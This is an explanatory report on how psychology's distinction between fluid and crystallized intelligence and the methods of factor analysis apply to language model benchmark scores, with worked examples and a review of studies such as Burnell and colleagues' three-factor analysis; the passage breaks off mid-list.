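# Stored knowledge and novel reasoning in language models: what ability profiles show

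## What do fluid and crystallized intelligence mean, and how might they apply to language models?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text and produces text in reply to a user. Current models have uneven abilities. Some have contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about how fluids flow, yet leading models still make mistakes that few people would make. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and models from several companies got it wrong. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The best model got all four variants right every time in 92.4% of the groups. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's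 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A distinction from psychology may explain why a system can manage the harder task and fail the easier one. In people, crystallized intelligence (Gc) is the ability to use learned knowledge and skills, while fluid intelligence (Gf) is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that specific prior learning does little to help with. A model with high Gc and low Gf would do well where its training had supplied an answer or a method, and badly elsewhere, even on problems that look easy to people. The neon sign is a reason for caution, though, because failing to see a letter correctly is neither a lack of knowledge nor a lack of reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded.

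### Cattell's two abilities

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the two terms in a 1943 paper on testing adults. According to the definitions quoted in *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), fluid ability is a general ability to "discriminate and perceive relations between any fundaments, new or old", where a fundament is any item that can be compared with another. Crystallized ability consists of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". These habits first form through fluid ability but then work without fresh insight.

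A vocabulary test is a standard measure of crystallized ability. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) used a version in which an examiner says a word and the person explains what it means. Someone who hasn't learned the word "reluctant" can't work out its meaning by reasoning. The paper's measure of fluid ability was a set of matrix puzzles, in which the person sees a grid of figures with one missing and picks the missing one from five options. In a simple puzzle, every row might hold a circle, a square and a triangle, with one dot in each figure of the first row, two in the second and three in the third. If the last figure is missing, it must be a triangle with three dots. The person has probably never seen that grid before and has to find the rule in it.

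Many problems can be solved with either fluid or crystallized intelligence. John Horn, a student of Cattell's, gave the example of a hospital with 100 patients, of whom an even number have one leg and wear a shoe, while half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are in use? Someone who has learned algebra can write *x* for the number of one-legged patients and add their *x* shoes to the 2 × (100 − *x*)/2 shoes worn by the others, which makes 100. A child who knows no algebra may notice that the two-legged patients also average one shoe each, so there must be 100 shoes. Both methods give the same answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which ability was used.

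Brown concludes from archived letters that Cattell adopted and renamed a distinction drawn by the psychologist Donald Hebb between "intelligence A", the power to reason, and "intelligence B", the skill gained through experience. Hebb had arrived at the distinction by testing patients after brain surgery. One man who had lost part of his right temporal lobe to surgery scored 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on language tests but below the mean on several tests without language, and failed one of these completely. An examiner who gave only the usual intelligence test would have found nothing wrong. Hebb therefore wanted separate tests for separate abilities, while Cattell had until then been looking for a single measure of intelligence free of cultural influence.

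### General, broad and narrow abilities

Fluid and crystallized ability are distinct but correlated. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to do well at matrix puzzles. Scores on mental tests correlate positively whatever the tests contain, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Factor analysis, a statistical method that infers a few underlying variables from the correlations among many scores, can summarize this pattern in a single general factor, *g*. This factor accounts for about half of the variation between people in any one domain of ability, according to Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*.

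The other half could reflect more specific abilities. In 1963 Cattell gave 277 seventh and eighth graders a mixture of tests, some that relied heavily on knowledge of their culture and some designed to rely on it as little as possible, and found two general factors instead of one. Horn later added other broad abilities and, like Cattell, rejected a higher *g* above them. John Carroll, who reanalysed a large collection of earlier test data, kept *g* above the broad abilities.

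The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines their work in a hierarchy of three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid and crystallized intelligence, processing speed, short-term memory and visual processing. Statisticians call variables like these group factors because only some of the tests share each one. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as knowledge of word meanings. In this model, the trouble with the neon sign would fall mostly under visual processing, so a knowledge score and a reasoning score would miss it.

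### Different courses over the life span

The best-known evidence that the two abilities differ comes from ageing. Lövdén and colleagues review studies that test the same people repeatedly, which find that average performance on fluid tests starts to fall in middle age or earlier and then falls faster. Crystallized abilities grow through middle age and decline less afterwards. A single ability behind both kinds of test would not easily explain these different patterns.

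Age curves from larger samples support dividing intelligence into more than two parts. Hartshorne and Germine (2015), in *When does cognitive functioning peak?*, combined norms from standard intelligence and memory tests with results from 48,537 people who took short tests online. According to MIT News' *The rise and fall of cognitive skills*, processing speed peaked at 18 or 19, while short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to drop at about 35. Both often count as fluid, yet they peaked at different ages. Vocabulary peaked later, in the late 40s on the older test norms and in the late 60s or early 70s online. Hartshorne and Germine suggest that better education and more jobs with a lot of reading may explain this difference. If so, the differences between age groups partly reflect when people were born.

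Most fluid tests have a time limit, and Ghisletta and Lecerf (2018), in *Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence*, point out that older people work more slowly, so a falling score may reflect speed as much as reasoning. Average fluid and crystallized ability diverge with age, but Lövdén and colleagues report that about two thirds of the variance in how abilities change with age is common to all of them. Someone who loses more reasoning than average also tends to gain less vocabulary, or lose more, than average.

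### Does fluid ability build knowledge?

Cattell also proposed investment theory, which holds that people develop crystallized ability by using fluid ability to learn. A child who grasps new relations more easily would then acquire more knowledge than a classmate taught the same lessons.

Kievit and colleagues put this to a test with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 returned about a year and a half later. Write *V* for a person's vocabulary score at the first session, *M* for the matrix score, and Δ for the change in a score by the second session. Leaving out constants and error terms, their model was:

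Δ*V* = β₁*V* + γ₁*M*

Δ*M* = β₂*M* + γ₂*V*

The β terms account for the tendency of people who start high to gain less. The γ terms represent the effect of each ability on growth in the other, and the theories differ in the values they predict. In investment theory, reasoning helps vocabulary grow but vocabulary doesn't help reasoning grow, so γ₁ is positive and γ₂ is zero. In a rival account, mutualism, each ability helps the other grow, so both terms are positive. In a third account, *g* alone drives both scores, and there are no direct links between them.

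Mutualism fitted the data best by a wide margin. People who began with better vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and people who began with better matrix reasoning gained more in vocabulary. This result is compatible with the link Cattell proposed, but it adds a second one that investment theory leaves out. But the study used only one test per ability and two sessions, and its participants were already past childhood, when Cattell thought fluid ability mattered most. In *More than “just 1 g”?*, Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) are more critical of investment theory, calling direct support for it limited. They cite a 2004 study by Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle, which found that fluid ability did not appear to turn into crystallized ability in the way Cattell described.

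### What psychologists still dispute

Some researchers doubt that fluid and crystallized are the right categories. In 2005 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard found that a model grouping abilities into verbal, perceptual and image rotation (VPR) fitted human test scores better. Major, Johnson and Deary (2012) repeated the comparison in *Comparing Models of Intelligence in Project TALENT*, using a nationally representative study of American high school students from 1960. The VPR model again fitted the data better than both the CHC model and Horn's extended version of Cattell's theory.

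This matters for interpreting almost any pair of tests. A vocabulary item and a matrix puzzle differ in how much they depend on learning, but also in whether they use words or pictures. Hebb's patient, who kept language but did worse on nonverbal tests, fits the VPR categories at least as well as Cattell's. The same confusion is likely with language models, which learn mainly from text. A model that defines words well but fails matrix puzzles may lack fluid ability, or it may read images badly. Presenting the puzzle in words or as a grid of numbers would help distinguish these explanations.

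Psychologists also disagree about which of Cattell's abilities is closer to *g*. Sarraf and colleagues describe two lines of evidence that seem to conflict. When researchers compare broad abilities, they often cannot statistically distinguish fluid intelligence from *g*. When they compare single tests, those of crystallized ability, especially vocabulary, tend to have the highest loadings on *g*, meaning that their scores depend on it most strongly.

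Both findings can be true. In the CHC model, a test depends on *g* through a broad ability, so its loading on *g* is its loading on that ability multiplied by the ability's loading on *g*. To use invented figures, if fluid intelligence has a loading of 0.98 on *g* and a matrix test has a loading of 0.65 on fluid intelligence, the test's loading on *g* is 0.64. If crystallized intelligence has a loading of 0.85 on *g* and a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.85 on crystallized intelligence, that test's loading on *g* is 0.72. The vocabulary test has the higher loading because it measures crystallized intelligence better than the matrix test measures fluid intelligence.

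The arithmetic does not show what *g* is. Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues argued in 2011 that *g* and fluid ability are the same capacity, and that knowledge tests reflect it because people used it to learn. Sarraf and colleagues, who doubt investment theory, instead propose a new theory of their own, in which general ability has two separate sources. So if language models' scores turn out to share a general factor, its existence alone is not evidence that the factor is fluid reasoning.

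### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network text in small pieces called tokens, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody enters facts or rules by hand. The network learns to complete "The capital of Australia is" correctly because doing so reduces its error, and it picks up grammar, styles of argument and methods of calculation for the same reason.

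Developers then train the network further using examples of good answers, human or automatic ratings, and problems with checkable solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming. On the checkable problems, the network tries many solutions, and the training program strengthens the patterns that led to correct ones. The result is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

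A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. All information specific to a conversation comes through the prompt, which includes the user's question and any documents, examples or earlier messages. For example, a model can draw on its weights to name the capital of Australia, and it can use the prompt to answer questions about a pasted contract that was not in its training data. The steps that a reasoning model writes are added to this temporary text, and the model can use them in later steps.

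### Facts, procedures and novel reasoning

This report distinguishes three ways a model might answer a question correctly. It may draw on *stored knowledge*, meaning facts and solutions from training that it can reproduce without being given the source. It may apply a *learned procedure*, a method acquired in training that works on inputs it has not seen. Or it may use *novel reasoning* to solve a problem for which it has stored neither the answer nor a ready-made method.

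Multiplication shows why learned procedures are hard to classify as knowledge or reasoning. The answer to 7 × 8 appears many times in any large body of text, so a model can memorize it. The product of 48,317 and 2,906 is 140,409,202, and it is very unlikely that any training text contains that calculation. A model that gets it right without a calculator has to compute it, for instance by long multiplication. This counts as reasoning if reasoning means success on unseen problems, but anyone who asks where the method came from will count it as knowledge, because the method isn't new. Psychologists tend to take the second view. Lövdén and colleagues include procedural knowledge and numeracy under crystallized ability (Gc), so in people it covers both stored facts and learned procedures. Many tests of language models, by contrast, treat any unseen question as a test of reasoning.

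Other tasks combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) includes a sequence built from the names of the months. Each term is the month spelled backwards, cut to three letters, with its number attached, so March becomes "hcr3". Solving it requires recalling the list of months and applying three simple operations. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not find the reversal on its own but continued the sequence correctly when given a short description that named that step. One wrong answer in the same exercise gave "une6" for June instead of "enu6", with the right month and number but without the reversal. A single score for the item would record a failure without showing that the knowledge was there.

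Learned procedures also vary in how widely they apply. Long multiplication works on one kind of problem, while "try a smaller case first" helps with many otherwise unrelated problems. A model that has learned enough general methods could solve many problems that look new. The difference between using a learned procedure and novel reasoning is therefore a matter of degree, which is one reason the AI researcher François Chollet prefers to define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

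### Why the human pattern may not carry over

In investment theory, the ability to reason comes first, and people gain knowledge by using it. A language model starts with random weights and has neither knowledge nor the ability to reason. Learning to predict text gives it both facts and ways of reasoning, the latter from arguments and worked solutions that people have written down. Training on checkable problems usually comes later, when the model already knows a great deal. Because the model learns its reasoning from data, one could call all of it crystallized in Cattell's original sense. If models have an order of investment, it may well run from knowledge to reasoning. Kievit and colleagues found that vocabulary helps later reasoning in young people, which makes this order less strange than it would have seemed to Cattell. However, people and models learn too differently for one to be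 evidence about the other.

Fluid and crystallized intelligence mainly describe how people differ from one another. Ageing affects the two differently, so researchers can observe them separating without intervening. A model with fixed weights does not age, so to find out whether its knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, researchers have to compare scores across many models, or alter one ability in a single model and see what happens to the other.

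## How does factor analysis infer abilities from test scores?

Researchers who compare many language models begin with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled one with 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of the cells had a score, partly because the newer benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few abilities that underlie the scores in such a table.

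Suppose that 100 language models take four tests. Two consist of factual questions, one on history and one on chemistry. The other two consist of newly written puzzles, one on logic and one on number sequences.

### From scores to correlations

Tests differ in difficulty and spread, so researchers first put the scores on a common scale. They subtract the test's average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A language model with a standardized score of 1 in history is one standard deviation above the sample average. The correlation between two tests is the average, over all the models, of the product of their standardized scores. It is close to 1 when the same models do well on both tests, and close to 0 when doing well on one is unrelated to doing well on the other.

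Suppose the correlations come out like this:

| | History | Chemistry | Logic | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chemistry | 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Logic | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Numbers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold. But a history score predicts a chemistry score better than it predicts either puzzle score, and the two puzzle scores likewise predict each other better than they predict history or chemistry scores. The rest of the analysis uses only this table of correlations, not the average scores, so it would give the same result if every model had scored 20 points higher in logic.

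### The common-factor model

The standard equation is:

*x* = Λ*f* + ε

For one language model, *x* is the list of its standardized scores on the *p* tests, here four. The list *f* contains its scores on *k* factors, the unobserved abilities, where *k* is smaller than *p*. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings with a row for each test and a column for each factor. Each loading is the change in one test score, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. ε (epsilon) is the list of what the factors don't explain in each test score.

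With one factor for knowledge and one for reasoning, the line for the history test might be:

history = 0.95 × knowledge + 0 × reasoning + remainder

The 0.95 comes from the correlations. The model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to the factors and to one another, so two tests can correlate only through the factors. Golino and Epskamp (2017), in *Exploratory graph analysis*, give the general result:

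Σ = ΛΨΛᵀ + Θ

Here Σ is the table of correlations between tests, Ψ is the table of correlations between factors, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Θ contains the variances of the remainders. If two tests depend on the same single factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. History and chemistry correlate 0.9, so if their loadings are equal, each must be √0.9, or about 0.95. For a fact test and a puzzle test, the product also includes the correlation between the two factors. Since 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.78 is about 0.7, the correlation between knowledge and reasoning must be 0.78.

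Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, in this case 90%. The remaining 10% is unique to the test. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, divide this unique variance into random error and specific variance, which is systematic but affects only one test. On a benchmark, specific variance could come from an unusual answer format that some language models handle badly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that because the remainder captures such quirks separately, they do not distort the estimates of ability.

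Real correlations are less tidy than these, and software estimates the loadings that reproduce them most closely. In an exploratory analysis, every test may load on every factor. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher sets some loadings to zero in advance, such as the fact tests' loadings on the reasoning factor, and checks whether the restricted model still fits the data.

### Principal components

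Many studies use principal component analysis (PCA) instead. PCA finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most across language models. This sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones, and the process continues until there are as many components as tests. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue. Each test's standardized scores have a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for four tests add up to 4.

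In the example, the components are easy to describe:

| Component | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests added together | 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 3.3 | 82.5% |
| Facts minus puzzles | 1 + 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.5 | 12.5% |
| History minus chemistry | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Logic minus numbers | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 2.5% |

Kearns shows that treating components as abilities amounts to using the common-factor equation with ε set to zero. The components have to account for all the variance in the scores, including random error and variance specific to individual tests, so they tend to appear to explain more than factors do. In *Best Practices in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Costello and Osborne (2005) applied both methods to 24,599 students' answers to a questionnaire about themselves. Three components accounted for almost 70% of the variance, while three factors accounted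 for about 60%. So if the first component explains 80% of the variance in a set of benchmarks, that figure is not directly comparable with a percentage from a factor analysis.

Preacher and MacCallum note that factor analysis and PCA give similar results when the tests have little unique variance, as in the example. Kasper and Ünlü (2013), in *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, found that PCA did surprisingly well in their simulations. PCA is a reasonable way to condense a table of scores, but treating a component as an ability that underlies the scores is a problem.

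### How many factors?

The most common rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a component should account for more variance than a single test. In the example, only the sum of all four tests passes, with an eigenvalue of 3.3, so the rule keeps one factor even though the correlations were designed to contain two pairs.

Preacher and MacCallum explain that the mathematical result behind the rule gives only a minimum number of factors, and only for a whole population that the model fits exactly. Researchers often read that minimum as the actual number. *Risky Business*, a critique of factor analysis in survey research, criticizes the rule because eigenvalues also depend on the number of tests. Suppose the language models took five fact tests and five puzzle tests, with the same correlations of 0.9 and 0.7 as before. The eigenvalue for facts minus puzzles would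 rise from 0.5 to 1.1, and the rule would now keep two factors, even though the models' abilities were the same.

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and the researcher keeps the factors that come before the last large drop. Here the values fall from 3.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.1. The researcher will keep one factor if only the first drop seems large, or two if the second does as well. Scree plots are more useful with more tests, because a row of small eigenvalues then shows where the plot levels off.

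Parallel analysis replaces this judgement with a comparison with random data. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes the procedure, in which a computer generates, say, 100 tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and calculates the eigenvalues of each. The researcher keeps a real eigenvalue only if it exceeds the average, or the 95th percentile, of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. Random data are a fair standard because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even when there are no factors.

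Parallel analysis comes in two versions, which give different results for the example. One uses the correlation table as it stands. Random scores for 100 models on four tests have a second eigenvalue of slightly over 1, well above the real 0.5, so this version keeps one factor. The other version first replaces each 1 on the table's diagonal with an estimate of the variance that the test shares with the rest. This lowers the second eigenvalue to about 0.32 for the real scores and roughly 0.1 for the random ones, so this version keeps two factors. Preacher and MacCallum describe the version with shared variance, while *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* prefers the unaltered table because it has often performed better in comparisons. A report that parallel analysis found a single factor is hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers ran.

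Golino and Epskamp tested several rules on simulated data for which they knew the number of factors. One set-up resembles the example, with two factors that correlate 0.7 and five test items for each. Parallel analysis of the shared variance found both factors in at least 98% of the data sets with 500 or more cases, but in only 64% of those with 100 cases. With four factors and the same correlation between them, it found all four in 40% of the data sets overall. Studies of language models often include fewer than 100 models, so failing to find a second factor is weak evidence that there isn't one.

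In the same two-factor set-up, the eigenvalue rule found both factors in almost none of the larger data sets, probably because of how Golino and Epskamp applied it. The rule is meant for the full correlation table, but they used eigenvalues from their parallel analysis, which had already removed the unique variance. Preacher and MacCallum list this among the common misuses of the rule. With the values Golino and Epskamp simulated, the second eigenvalue of the full table would be about 1.25, and the rule would have kept it.

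No rule for choosing the number of factors is reliable by itself, so *Algorithmic jingle jungle*, a comparison of factor-analysis software, recommends using several. Preacher and MacCallum add that when the rules disagree, the researcher should try different numbers of factors and see which result makes sense.

### Rotation and the naming of factors

Even when everyone agrees that there are two factors, the correlations do not determine what the factors are. All the descriptions below reproduce the invented correlations exactly:

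| Description | Loadings of each fact test | Loadings of each puzzle test | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before rotation | 0.89 on overall ability, 0.32 on a contrast | 0.89 on overall ability, −0.32 on the contrast | 0 |
| Orthogonal rotation | 0.86 on knowledge, 0.41 on reasoning | 0.41 on knowledge, 0.86 on reasoning | 0 |
| Oblique rotation | 0.95 on knowledge, 0 on reasoning | 0 on knowledge, 0.95 on reasoning | 0.78 |

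Different descriptions of the abilities can fit the scores equally well, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which one is right. One analyst could report a single overall ability plus a tendency to be better at facts or at puzzles, while another could report two strongly related abilities. Switching between such descriptions is called rotation, because the loadings can be treated as coordinates and switching turns the axes.

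Researchers usually look for simple structure, in which each factor has high loadings on a few tests and low loadings on the others. An orthogonal rotation forces the factors to be uncorrelated. In the example, this gives every fact test a loading of 0.41 on reasoning, only because models that know more facts also tend to reason better. An oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate and produces a cleaner result. Preacher and MacCallum recommend oblique rotation in general, as do Costello and Osborne. If the factors are unrelated, it gives nearly the same answer as an orthogonal rotation. Knowledge and reasoning are clearly correlated in people, which is a further reason to use it here.

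The last step is to name the factors, and the mathematics doesn't determine the names. An analyst sees that history and chemistry have high loadings on a factor and calls it knowledge. A 1967 article by J. Scott Armstrong, which Preacher and MacCallum re-examine, shows how this can go wrong. In it, a fictional analyst called Tom Swift takes 11 measurements of 63 metal boxes. The measurements all derive from five basic properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Swift runs a PCA, keeps the components with eigenvalues above 1, applies an orthogonal rotation and gets three components, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. After he adds nine more measurements, he gets five components, with names such as impressiveness and cohesiveness, but density and cost per pound still share one component.

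Armstrong took this as a warning against using factor analysis to discover theories. Preacher and MacCallum instead blame Swift's methods and his data. Quantities such as volume are products of the basic dimensions, and the factor model only allows for sums. Their criticism is fair, but Swift could not tell from his output that anything was wrong, and someone who analyses benchmark scores is in much the same position.

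### General and group factors together

*The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* defines a bifactor model as one in which every test loads on a general factor and on one group factor. The group factors are uncorrelated with the general factor. In the example, each test could have a loading of 0.84 on the general factor and 0.45 on its group factor. The general factor then contributes 0.7 (0.84²) to every correlation, and the group factor adds 0.2 (0.45²) to the correlation between two tests in the same pair.

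A statistic called omega hierarchical (ω_h) measures how much of the variance in the total score comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

The four general loadings sum to 3.35, and the square of that sum is 11.2. The variance of the total score is 13.2, the sum of all 16 entries in the correlation table. So ω_h is 11.2/13.2, or 0.85. Some older reliability measures also count the variance from group factors. *Reliability Estimation in Multidimensional Scales* shows through simulations that these measures usually overstate how well a total score measures the general factor. Omega total, one of these measures, would be 0.97 in the example.

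Many researchers would take an ω_h of 0.85 as evidence that the four tests measure essentially one thing. The *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* treats an ω_h of at least 0.80 as a sign of this, provided that the general factor also accounts for 70% of the shared variance. The invented tests meet both conditions. Bernaards, in *Bifactor Rotation and Reliability Coefficients*, sensibly describes such figures as aids to thinking and warns against using them to make the decision. An ω_h of 0.85 means that the total score is a good summary of how the models differ overall, but there can still be a real difference between knowledge and reasoning.

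The statistic also does not identify what the general factor is. The loadings of 0.84 come from assuming that the general factor affects facts and puzzles equally. The correlations fit just as well if the fact tests load 0.95 on the general factor and have no group factor, while the puzzle tests load 0.74 on the general factor and 0.60 on a group factor for reasoning. In that version, the general factor is knowledge, and the puzzles measure knowledge plus something else. Another version that fits equally well makes the general factor reasoning. ω_h is about 0.85 in all three versions. Psychologists' dispute over whether *g* is closer to fluid or crystallized ability could therefore arise again with language models, and four tests of this kind could not settle it.

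### What a common cause does to the factors

Now suppose that the language models in the example differ greatly in size, measured by the number of weights, and that size explains 60% of the variance in every test. Each test then correlates √0.6, or about 0.77, with size. Any two tests correlate 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.6 simply because larger models do better on both. To remove this influence, the researcher subtracts 0.6 from each correlation and divides by 0.4, the variance that each test has left:

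- within a pair, (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75
- across pairs, (0.7 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.25

The eigenvalues change from 3.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 to 2.25, 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The same rule now keeps two factors instead of one, and ω_h falls from 0.85 to 0.44. A researcher who had tested only models of one size would have seen figures like the second set and might have concluded that knowledge and reasoning are largely separate.

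Neither analysis is wrong, because knowledge and reasoning rise together as models get bigger but vary more independently among models of the same size. Kearns argues that an analysis of benchmark scores should include size as a cause of abilities, because otherwise the general factor may reflect little more than size. Data from actual models are needed to test this.

### What factors cannot show

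A factor describes differences among the models in the sample. If every model has a skill to the same degree, scores on a test of that skill do not vary, so the test cannot correlate with other tests or contribute to a factor. For instance, all current models can write grammatical English, so an analysis of them would find no factor for grammar, however important grammar is to what they do. The analysis would also miss a skill that every model lacks.

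The same thing happens gradually as models improve. Krakauer points out that a benchmark becomes useless for factor analysis once the leading models all approach the maximum score. Kasper and Ünlü describe a similar problem with the German driving theory test, where most candidates have trained until they can pass. When scores on a test vary so little, an analyst may find too few dimensions.

The results also depend on which models are in the table. Psychologists try to test a representative sample of a population, but Kearns doubts that language models form a population in this sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the models on offer change quickly. Krakauer removed models one at a time from an analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks. Removing DeepSeek V3 turned the direction of the first component by 5.6 degrees, which is small but well above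 the average of 1.9 degrees for all the models. In an analysis with four benchmarks, removing any one model turned it by no more than 0.2 degrees.

The choice of tests also limits the result. Preacher and MacCallum explain that a common factor must affect at least two tests, and they cite a recommendation of at least four. If a set of benchmarks has only one test of novel reasoning, factor analysis cannot find a factor for that ability, because whatever is unique to the test goes into its remainder. Even two tests may not be enough. If both fact tests in the example were multiple choice and both puzzle tests required written answers, the factors might represent answer formats.

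Finally, finding a factor does not show what caused the scores to correlate. Golino and Epskamp cite work by Han van der Maas and colleagues showing that mutualism, the account that Kievit and colleagues' results favoured, can also produce data with a general factor, with no common cause behind the abilities. For language models, company budgets could be an even simpler explanation. A company with a large budget can buy more text, which improves its model's knowledge, and pay for more training on problems with checkable solutions, which improves its reasoning. Scores on the two kinds of test would then correlate across companies, even if knowledge and reasoning were unrelated inside every model.

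## Do benchmark results separate into knowledge and reasoning?

The fact tests and puzzles in the invented example formed two pairs by design, but a single question in a real benchmark can require factual knowledge, careful reading and reasoning. Factor analyses of real scores disagree. One found three factors, a second found a general factor plus a single group factor, and a third found eight factors. The first two covered models released between 2020 and early 2024, all weak by current standards, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

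### Three factors in early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. The models included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Scores on most pairs of tasks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.56. The researchers chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits the data against how many quantities it has to estimate. The method favoured three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance.

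They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Language modelling here means predicting ordinary text, such as tweets, one token at a time. The loadings of seven tasks show what the factors contain:

| Task | What the model has to do | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiFact | Recall facts | 0.82 | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| NaturalQuestions | Answer questions about a supplied passage | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
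| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating common misconceptions | −0.15 | −0.06 | 1.03 |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Synthetic reasoning | Match patterns described in words | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

(A loading can slightly exceed 1 when the factors are allowed to correlate.)

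Burnell and colleagues found a reasoning factor but no knowledge factor. The maths problems and pattern puzzles loaded heavily on reasoning and hardly at all on the other two factors. The researchers had classed WikiFact, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA as knowledge tests, but WikiFact and HellaSwag loaded on comprehension, along with tasks such as summarizing news articles, and TruthfulQA loaded on reasoning.

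WikiFact is the closest of these tasks to a pure test of stored knowledge, because a model must have the facts in its weights. NaturalQuestions includes the relevant passage in the prompt, yet scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.92. Models that had stored more facts were also better at reading, so the analysis was unlikely to separate these abilities.

TruthfulQA scores, surprisingly, correlated 0.92 with GSM8K and only 0.50 with WikiFact. Burnell and colleagues suggest that this is because a model has to reason out the right answer and resist a stored falsehood. MMLU scores correlated about equally with WikiFact (0.84) and GSM8K (0.85), which makes sense because some MMLU subjects mostly require facts and others require calculation. An overall MMLU score is therefore a poor measure of either knowledge or reasoning.

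The three-factor solution fitted the data badly. Two common measures of fit, CFI and TLI, should be at least 0.95 by the usual standard, but they were 0.70 and 0.61. RMSEA, a measure of error, should be no more than about 0.08, but it was 0.26. Burnell and colleagues had expected trouble with so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that estimates the number of factors along with the loadings. It also favoured three factors, with nearly the same tasks in each. This agreement gives some reassurance about the method, but both analyses used the same 29 models.

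Two of the models dominate the reasoning factor. InstructGPT davinci-003 scored 3.58 standard deviations above average on it and davinci-002 scored 3.11, while only one other model scored above 0.61. Together, the two account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning, calculated by squaring and adding the published scores. Both came from OpenAI and had similar training, so the factor may reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with them, which could have improved maths, pattern matching and truthfulness together.

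The same problem affects the link with instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further to follow instructions. Instruction tuning correlated 0.44 with reasoning and −0.50 with language modelling, and had no clear relation to comprehension. The negative correlation is plausible, because this training moves a model away from predicting text. But the result for reasoning depends heavily on the two davinci models. The other six instruction-tuned models average −0.08 on reasoning, not far above the average of −0.29 for the 21 models without this training.

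Burnell and colleagues found that model size, measured as the logarithm of the number of weights, correlated with all three factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. They conclude that size matters most for comprehension. But the 95% confidence intervals for comprehension (0.46 to 0.85) and reasoning (0.19 to 0.73) overlap widely, so the difference between those two correlations could easily be chance.

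### One general factor in a larger sample

Larger samples soon became available through the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance across 1,232 of these models. But many models on such a leaderboard are slightly altered copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed 85% of them as too similar to the rest, which left 591.

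Unlike Burnell and colleagues, they began with a theory. They sorted 12 tests into four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, with *g* above them:

- fluid reasoning: HellaSwag, GSM8K and a set of elementary maths questions
- quantitative knowledge: three other sets of maths questions
- reading and writing: Winogrande and two history tests with long passages
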